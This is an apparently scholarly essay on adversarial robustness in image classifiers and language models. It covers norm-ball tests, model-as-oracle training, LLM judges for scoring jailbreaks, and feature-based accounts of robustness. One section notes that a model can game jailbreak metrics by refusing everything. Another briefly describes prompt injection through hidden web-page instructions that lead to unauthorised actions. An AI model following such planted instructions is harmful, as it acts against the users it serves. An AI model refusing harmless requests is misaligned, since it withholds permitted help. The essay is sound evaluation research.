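A conservative radius is the easiest option, because everyone can apply the same limit without looking at the images. But a single radius has to be small enough for the image whose true label changes most easily. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Co and colleagues in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. As with the goldfinch, a radius small enough to exclude such cases leaves many harmless changes untested, and adaptive radii only partly solve this.

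Researchers can instead choose changes that should preserve the label by construction. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model by altering the background as much as they liked, while leaving the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. No norm-ball test could have fairly included these changes, because the altered images were so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also contain other digits.

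This approach can fail because the construction may not do what its designer expects. Gilmer and colleagues also drew a randomly oriented line across each digit, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error, but a line in the wrong place could make a 1 look like a 7. Rauter and colleagues' classifier fell to 7.9% accuracy after training on an algorithm's labels, which shows how much harm wrong assumptions can do. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some families of changes out of training to test whether a model handles harmless changes it hasn't seen.

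Of these options, only human checking tests the label itself, as Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires, but it is expensive. At the SCOOTER studies' price of about 4.3p per usable rating, one rating for each of the 600,000 altered digits in one of Tramèr and colleagues' training runs would cost about £26,000. People can check a sample of test images, but training needs a cheaper method.

### The model as its own oracle

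Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, use the model's own predictions as a more practical substitute for the oracle's labels. They wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier robust at 16/255, twice the usual limit. They divide the images in the ball around x into an oracle-invariant set, whose images keep x's true label, and an oracle-sensitive set, whose images don't. Ideally, the model's prediction would stay the same on the first set and match the oracle's label on the second.

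Ordinary adversarial training doesn't make this division. When Addepalli and colleagues raised its radius from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to images such as an altered picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer but is still labeled "frog".

Their method begins as ordinary adversarial training with a small radius that grows over time. Once the radius passes 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

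- To find images that keep their label, the attack includes a penalty for perceptual distance. A measure called LPIPS estimates this distance by comparing the activity that two images cause inside a neural network, in this case an averaged copy of the model in training. The model learns to give the altered image the same prediction as the original.
- To find images whose label may have changed, the attack first makes a large change, of at least 16/255, which produces an image x_far. It then trims the change back to the current radius. The model learns to give the trimmed image a blend of two predictions.

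If q(x) stands for the model's class probabilities, the blend is

target  =  α · q(x) + (1 − α) · q(x_far)

Suppose the model gives the original frog 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives x_far 20% for "frog" and 70% for "deer". With α = 0.8, the target for the trimmed image is 76% frog and 18% deer, so the model may become less certain as the frog starts to look like a deer.

On the largest network tested, this gave 58.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison, with almost identical clean accuracy. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 30.9% for the earlier method.

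The blend uses q(x_far) as a substitute oracle for what people see, but q(x_far) is wrong when the model misclassifies x_far, and those are the mistakes that training should remove. If the model predicts a deer where people still see a frog, x_far is a sensitivity error, and the target pushes the model partway towards repeating it. The target also reinforces invariance errors, where the model still predicts a frog but people see a deer.

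Addepalli and colleagues defend it on the grounds that large attacks on robust models tend to produce images that resemble the class the model predicts. This is true of some images, but perhaps not most. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, most participants agreed with the model's wrong answer on only about 284 of its 2,629 failures, or 11%. Those attacks were limited to 8/255, and the share is probably higher for the larger changes used here. A few hundred human labels for x_far would measure this share directly.

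The damage from a wrong substitute is limited, because the model also trains on clean images with their real labels and the blend includes the prediction for the original. An experiment that removed q(x_far) from the target, on a smaller network, suggests that it has a modest effect:

| Target for the trimmed image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
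| Blend of both predictions | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |
| Prediction for the original only | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% |

The gains in the first two columns are evidence for the method, since the tests use the dataset's labels rather than the model's predictions. The last column is harder to interpret because some of the attacked images may no longer fit their original label. For their main results at 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used two other attacks that they expect to preserve the label, so those scores are only as reliable as that expectation.

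### Judges for language models

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes free text, so someone has to read the answer to know whether an attack worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this makes robustness much harder to define and evaluate than it was for images. One of their main examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition. The prompt also has no natural limit, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt looked like.

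A model can answer a request that it should refuse, or refuse one that it should answer. As with the malicious file, each mistake has two routes:

| Mistake | As a sensitivity error | As an invariance error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | Reword a harmful request that it refuses | Edit a harmless request that it answers until the request is harmful |
| Refuses a harmless request | Reword a harmless request that it answers | Edit a harmful request that it refuses until the request is harmless |

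The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to fulfil a prohibited request. This leaves out the bottom row of the table, so a model can look perfectly safe by refusing everything, as Rando and colleagues point out. Wrongful refusals need a separate test. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Cui and colleagues, but warn that usefulness is subjective and depends on context. A rule like Brown and colleagues' 80% requirement would also help, by making a defence answer a fixed share of harmless requests before its attack success rate was considered.

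Early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of this test failing. A model asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The test counted this warning as a successful attack.

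Most researchers now use another language model to judge the answer. Davis and colleagues gave three judge models the same instructions and tested them on the same attack method, and the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. All three judges were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might agree more closely. Still, a difference between two published success rates means little if the studies used different judges.

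The alternative gives a language model only the answer and asks it to infer the request. It then tests whether the inferred request matches the original better than several similar decoys do. The range for the same attack method shrank from 82 percentage points to 12, and the results were closer to human labels on average.

The method can miss a successful attack if the answer is too incomplete to reveal the request. Davis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let r be the share of answers from which the request can be recovered, α the largest share of successful answers that conceal it, and β the largest share of unsuccessful answers that reveal it. The true success rate φ then satisfies

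(r − β) / (1 − β)  ≤  φ  ≤  r / (1 − α)

For example, if r is 30%, α is 25% and β is 2%, the true rate lies between about 29% and 40%. But estimating α and β requires knowing which answers really fulfilled the request, so people still have to label a sample.

Judges also make both kinds of error. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. This is a sensitivity error if the answer is equally harmful in either style. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdict when new context or a different definition of safety conflicted with their existing standards. Keeping the old verdict is an invariance error when the new information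 changes which verdict is right.

Checking a judge against human judgments once isn't enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable on another's, and that attacks can distort answers in ways that ordinary validation data doesn't cover. A robustness test usually involves both a different model and attacks.

Researchers also have to decide what the judge should look for. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that many evaluations overestimate success because they check only whether an answer contains harmful content. An attacker can disguise a request so heavily that the model writes something harmful but unrelated to the request. The model has still failed if the developer forbids such content, but the attacker has gained little. Counting every harmful answer can give a different success rate from counting only those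 that give the attacker what they wanted, so researchers should state which criterion they use.

Rando and colleagues describe a circularity similar to the one in Addepalli and colleagues' training. Suppose a developer protects a model with a filter that blocks harmful answers, and a researcher scores the result with a similar judge. If the filter and judge were identical, the attack success rate would be 0% by construction, however many harmful answers both missed. Using human judges would only partly solve this, since non-experts often can't tell whether technical instructions would work.

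Some attacks on language models avoid most of these problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model take an unauthorised action. If the action is sending an email, a program can check whether the model sent it. This check is the same kind of oracle as the sandbox for malicious files, and every research team that uses it gets the same answer.

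### Norm balls as a minimum test

Because these alternatives are hard to score, there is a good case for keeping norm balls. A radius and a labelled test set define a task that any two teams can repeat. Rando and colleagues call robustness within a norm ball a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition, and add that if researchers can't make progress on such carefully defined problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones.

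Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress, not only a security concern, because small changes can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. For measuring progress, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would make such changes.

Robustness within the ball is necessary, however, only where the true label stays the same throughout it.

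## Whether a robust classifier has learned the intended concept

Many researchers care about robustness for reasons that have little to do with attackers. People still recognise a slightly altered cat, so a classifier that does the same seems more likely to have learned what a cat is. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, make a careful version of this claim. If a network learns to ignore small changes that people also ignore, they argue, it will share more of its invariances with human perception and will tend to use similar features. A bolder version runs as follows:

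1. A model that has learned the concept keeps its answer whenever a change leaves the true label the same.
2. This model keeps its answer under small changes.
3. Therefore, this model has learned the concept.

"Learned the concept" can mean only that the model gives the same label as the oracle to every input that belongs to a class. A stricter definition would also require the model to do so for the right reasons, but the argument fails even without that requirement.

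This argument has the same form as "every square has four sides, this shape has four sides, so this shape is a square". A classifier that returns "cat" for every image satisfies both premises. The premises also concern different changes, because premise 2 leaves out large harmless changes, such as a new background, and includes any small change that alters the true label.

An attack shows that a model hasn't learned the intended concept if it changes the model's answer from right to wrong and someone has checked that the true label stayed the same. To prove that a model has learned the concept, one would have to show that its answer changes exactly when the true label does, over all inputs with a class, and that it gets at least one example of each class right.

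### How much evidence robustness gives

Robustness can still be evidence that a classifier has learned the intended concept, without proving it. Suppose 10% of candidate models have learned the concept, and all of them pass a robustness test because its radius is too small for any perturbation to change the true label. If 5% of the other models also pass, a model that passes has a 69% chance of having learned the concept. If half of the others pass, the chance is only 18%.

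Networks trained in the ordinary way almost never pass a robustness test, so it would be impressive if one did. Adversarial training optimises for the test itself, so it can increase the share of models that pass without increasing the share that have learned the concept. A pass is then weaker evidence that a model has learned the concept.

If the radius is too large, a high score is evidence that the classifier has not learned the intended concept. On MNIST at an L∞ radius of 0.3, a model that always agreed with people could score at most about 74%, so the adversarially trained model's 92% suggests that it has learned something else.

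### Overly robust features

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task that shows what a model might learn instead. Each input has a hidden value z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the following features:

- x₁ equals z/2, so it is 0.5 or −0.5. The true label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and it equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- Each of the remaining d features equals z/√d plus random noise with variance k.

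In the real world, k is high. At k = 100, x₂ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble a dataset tend to remove odd cases, and Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the true label 99% of the time.

The table compares three classifiers on this task, with d = 10,000 and no labelling mistakes:

| Classifier uses | Accuracy on cleaned data | Robust accuracy at 0.49 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle at k = 100 |
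|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50.5% |
| Average of the weak features | 84% | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The classifier that uses x₂ has 99% robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.99, since a change of that size can't move x₂ from 1 to below 0. But a change of 0.6 moves x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which flips the true label and doesn't change the prediction. An attacker can do this to every input the classifier gets right, so the classifier's agreement with the oracle under attack is 0%. The classifier that uses x₁ is always right, but it scores zero on the standard test at this radius.

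The results at 0.49 are more worrying. No change within that radius alters the true label, yet the test barely distinguishes a classifier that has learned the concept from one that does little better than chance outside the dataset. A better radius can't solve this, because the tester needs inputs on which x₁ and x₂ disagree, and cleaning the data removed most of them.

Tramèr and colleagues call features such as x₂ overly robust and give a likely example from MNIST. The number of pixels brighter than half the maximum presumably has little to do with whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good clue. This count withstands L∞ changes of 0.4, as does rounding every pixel to black or white.

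Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately planted such a feature in 2018. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class, and left it out of the test digits. An ordinary network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. A white pixel on a black border would remain easy to detect after an L∞ change of 0.4, so a network could rely on the planted pixel and still be very robust by that measure.

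A model can fit the training data at an excessive radius only if no two training images with different labels are closer than that radius. MNIST easily meets this condition under L∞. Images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them at a distance close to 1.

One other claim about the constructed task doesn't hold as stated. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data also uses the many weak features, and that tiny changes can therefore fool it. But x₁ already determines the true label, and the labelling mistakes in their task are random, so no other feature can improve on x₁. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is as accurate as possible and withstands any change below 0.5. In a footnote, they mention making x₁ hard to learn as a possible repair. A trained network might then rely on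 the weak features instead. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

If engineers know that the answer shouldn't depend on x₂, they can randomise x₂ during training, which leaves x₁ as the only reliable feature. Tramèr and colleagues similarly rotated and shifted each MNIST training digit slightly before attacking it. The resulting models agreed with people on more of the relabelled digits than models trained without this step, but at large training radii they still did worse than an undefended model. Rotations and shifts cover only some of the changes that people ignore, and engineers have to think of each kind of change in advance.

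### Non-robust features

The classifier that averages the weak features relies on a real pattern, but a tiny change can reverse it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image classifiers rely on patterns like this too. They define a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they give two conditions:

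useful:  E[ y · h(x) ]  ≥  ρ,  for some ρ > 0

robustly useful:  E[ min over allowed Δ of y · h(x + Δ) ]  ≥  γ,  for some γ > 0

The first condition requires the feature to match the label on average, and the second requires it to do so even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change. A feature is useful but non-robust if it clearly meets the first condition and fails the second.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

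1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier returns "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on many such pairs, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier had good accuracy on the ordinary photographs. It can't have learned to classify them from anything people could see in the training set, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

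In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training photograph, built a new image that produced nearly the same activity in the network's second-to-last layer. They started each search from an unrelated photograph so that features the network did not use would no longer match the label. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

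These experiments explain why an accurate classifier can be fragile, and why adversarial training changes which features a network uses. They don't establish that the remaining features are the ones people use. Neither condition refers to the oracle, and in Tramèr and colleagues' task the robust feature differs from the one the oracle uses. At a radius of 0.99, the sign of x₂ is robust, with a value of 0.98 in both formulas. The sign of x₁ defines the true label, but it counts as non-robust because the attacker can lower its value from 1 to −1. Adversarial training at that radius would favour x₂.

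Some attacks may not exploit any useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and cite earlier adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing. A successful attack therefore shows that a model hasn't learned the concept, but we need further tests to find out what it learned instead.

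### Four combinations of missing and surplus features

Wang and colleagues had tried in 2016 to derive robustness from features alone. They compare the features that the model extracts with those that the oracle uses, and distinguish four cases:

| Features the model is missing | Surplus features the model uses | Robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Some | No | No |
| None | Some | No | Yes |
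| None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Some | None | Yes | No |

Their version of robustness, which they call strong-robustness, doesn't involve pixel distance. It requires the model to give the same answer, with high probability, to any two inputs that the oracle labels alike and considers close. Their main theorem states that a model has this property if and only if

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂  implies  d₁(x, x′) < δ₁

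Here d₂ is the distance between the two inputs in the oracle's features, and d₁ is the distance in the model's features. So inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the model. (They express this by calling the model's topology "finer" than the oracle's, but under the usual convention, which their own appendix gives, it would be coarser.)

A surplus feature violates the condition because it can change a great deal while the oracle's features stay the same. A missing feature doesn't violate it, because inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for a model that uses only some of the oracle's features. The models in the last two rows of the table are therefore equally robust, although only one of them can have learned the concept. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives every input the same label, which they describe as strong-robust and useless.

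The classifier that relies on x₂ belongs in the first row of the table because it is missing x₁ and x₂ is surplus. The table lists such classifiers as neither robust nor accurate, yet on the cleaned data this one has 99% accuracy and 99% robust accuracy. It fails strong-robustness because changing x₂ from 1 to −1 changes its output but not the oracle's. But that is a change of 2, which is too large to fit in any norm ball of radius 0.99. The classifier is accurate because the surplus feature substitutes for the missing one, and the table does not account for this possibility.

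Strong-robustness would be much better evidence about a model's features than robustness in a norm ball, because it would rule out every surplus feature, including x₂. But testing it requires knowing which inputs the oracle considers close, and nobody can specify that when the oracle is a human labeller.

### Shared features and different thresholds

Wang and colleagues also claim that a model is always strong-robust if it uses exactly the oracle's features. This can't be right without a further assumption, because two classifiers can use the same feature but divide it at different points. Suppose the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 10, and the oracle and the model both use only an input's position. The oracle switches from A to B at 5, and the model switches at 6. The inputs 5.9 and 6.1 are close together and the oracle labels both B, but the model labels 5.9 A and 6.1 B.

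Their proof excludes this case by assuming that the model is "continuous almost everywhere". In ordinary mathematics, a function whose only jump is at 6 satisfies that description, since the probability of drawing exactly 6 is zero. But Wang and colleagues use the phrase for a much stronger requirement, that two inputs within some fixed distance δ₁ of each other get different answers with probability zero. If we draw two inputs independently and uniformly from the line and keep only pairs within 0.3 of each other, about 1.5% of the pairs fall on opposite sides of 6 and so get different answers.

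The assumption can hold if no data lie near the model's boundary, but it fails if the boundary runs through the data. Wang and colleagues also state a more general theorem that tolerates a small probability of such pairs. However, the 1.5% rate here understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker doesn't choose pairs at random. With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can change the model's answer for every input between 5.7 and 6.3, which is 6% of inputs.

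Using the right features therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is robust or correct. This model uses only the oracle's feature and still mislabels everything between 5 and 6.

### Different images with the same internal activity

Researchers can search for large changes to an image that a network ignores, rather than check whether it ignores small ones. Jacobsen and colleagues did this on ImageNet with an invertible network, which loses no information before its last step. The network converts an image into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as the scores for the 1,000 classes and ignores the rest. Because the conversion is reversible, researchers can combine the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then run the network backwards to get a new image.

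The new images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network classified 70.5% of the standard validation photographs correctly, which is comparable to the 69.6% and 75.3% achieved by two widely used networks. Jacobsen and colleagues then tried a conventional network, ResNet-152. It can't run backwards, so they used a step-by-step search instead and found images of different things with approximately equal scores.

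Identical scores are stronger evidence than an identical label. A network may give two pictures the same label but be less confident about one of them, which a person could use as a warning. Here both pictures get the same scores, so the scores give no such warning.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to identify the class but not for using all of them. They trained a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. On the digits with a planted pixel, this lowered the invertible network's test error from 57.1% to 34.7%, a large improvement, but the network still relied heavily on the pixel.

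None of these networks had undergone adversarial training, and Engstrom and colleagues found that it makes a great difference. They looked at a network's representation R(x), the activity in its second-to-last layer. Starting from a photograph x₁, they searched for a change Δ that would make its representation match that of a second photograph x₂:

minimise over Δ:  ‖ R(x₁ + Δ) − R(x₂) ‖

The result still looked like x₁ with an ordinary network but came to resemble x₂ with an adversarially trained one. With the adversarially trained network, the search got close to the target representation only when it was allowed to move much further from x₁ than the training radius. The resemblance also held for photographs of classes the network hadn't seen in training.

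This is the best evidence that a robust classifier has learned the intended concept, because the benefit extends far beyond the norm balls used in training. But a gradient search that fails to find two different-looking images with the same representation doesn't prove that none exist, and adversarial training may make such images harder to find without removing them.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather et al., 2023) tested how closely networks' invariances resemble those of people. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces the same activity as a natural one in a chosen layer of a network. If the network's invariances matched those of people, people would recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the natural input. Human participants typically couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of standard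 networks at all, whether the networks processed images or sounds.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to a different type of network, reports that adversarial training helped more than anything else Feather and colleagues tried, but that no model matched people. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that many of the invariances come from the individual network, not the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Matching the late layers of several networks at once could produce natural-looking, recognisable images, while matching the late layers of a single network still produced unrecognisable ones.

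### Images that a network confidently assigns to a class

The metamer studies begin with a natural input, whereas Salvatore and colleagues began with random noise. Each step of their search changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's probability for a chosen class, such as "cat", and reset any pixel that left the range from 0 to 1. The search stopped when the network was 90% confident. They repeated this up to a million times per class.

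They measured the number of independent directions in the resulting images with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²  /  (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. This formula gave the figures of about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

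Salvatore and colleagues conclude that machines and people are "exponentially" misaligned, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. One of several weaknesses in their comparison is that people still see a cat after any small change to a clear picture of one, in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images that people call "cat" therefore also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, and a collection of natural photographs understates that number.

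This objection matters less for the participation ratio than one might expect. Suppose a set of photographs has a participation ratio of 10 and a pixel standard deviation of 0.25. Adding clearly visible independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel raises the ratio only to about 13, so slightly noisy photographs of cats can't explain a gap between 10 and 3,060. People also accept drawings, odd colours and unfamiliar backgrounds, which photographs in a dataset may not include, and nobody knows how much these would add to the ratio.

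The starting point matters more, because the search samples only the parts of a region nearest to noise. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 reflects the noise at least as much as the network's whole "cat" region.

A test on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, provides similar evidence. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and others that matched a string of random letters. Both sets had a participation ratio above 135,000 and looked like noise. The measure didn't distinguish the meaningful phrases from the random letters. This could mean that CLIP's representation of a bedroom has almost as little structure as its response to random letters, or that the search stops too early to reveal the difference.

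### What the correlation with robustness establishes

The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, where it reached about 250. It also fell with robust accuracy among ImageNet networks with at least 70% clean accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues take this as support for their argument that large regions make networks fragile by lying close to every image.

They also calculated the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in 3,072 dimensions. The squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and about 50 for those with the full number, so the ordinary L2 distance fell from about 22 to about 7. An attack within the leaderboard limit of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.7, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away as such an attack can reach. The calculation matches the direction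 of the effect but doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

The correlation doesn't show which factor causes the other, or whether adversarial training causes both. A robust network resists small changes by design, so a search that starts from noise must change the image more before the network becomes confident. The images then lose more of their original randomness, and the participation ratio falls. Some correlation would appear even if the network's regions near real photographs had stayed the same.

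The fixed threshold of 90% also makes the networks hard to compare. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in the CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The search therefore has to find an exceptional image for a robust network but only a routine one for an ordinary network. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold by its confidence in real photographs. None of the 18 networks was explicitly trained to have smaller regions. Researchers could test the causal claim by training networks to have smaller regions, without adversarial training, and measuring whether robust accuracy rises.

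Even so, the few recognisable animals came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which suggests that the measure tracks some resemblance to human perception.

### Why more robust networks can look both better and worse

Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks were closer to people, but Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust models made more invariance errors on MNIST. Both findings can be right because the two studies tested different inputs.

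The search from noise mostly finds images people can't label, which don't count as invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues instead tested genuine digits altered into other digits. A network can improve on the unrecognizable images while getting worse on the altered digits.

To see how, extend the line so that it runs from 0 to 100. As before, the true label is A below 5 and B from 5 to 10, but inputs above 10 are now noise and have no label. Compare two models:

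| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from A to B at | 5 | 5.3 |
| Confident about B | From 5 to 100 | From 5.3 to 20 |
| Length of noise confidently labelled B | 90 | 10 |
| Labelled inputs it gets wrong | None | 5 to 5.3 |

The robust model would do better in a search that starts from noise, since its confident region contains only a ninth as much noise as the ordinary model's. But it still returns A at 5.1, so it would do worse than the ordinary model on a test that moves inputs across the true boundary.

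The radii also differ. The MNIST changes often altered the true label, while changes within the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 do so much less often, so adversarial training at that limit has less opportunity to create invariance errors. But the radius can't be the whole explanation, because even MNIST models trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model on the relabelled digits.

Tramèr and colleagues themselves point out another reason why Engstrom and colleagues' result is compatible with the MNIST findings. Engstrom and colleagues studied activity in an internal layer, while the MNIST findings concern only the final label. A robust network may represent a 3 and its altered version quite differently and still label both as 3.

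Neither Salvatore and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same networks. Running both would show whether the training that removes noise from a network's "cat" region also moves the boundary between cats and dogs away from where people put it.
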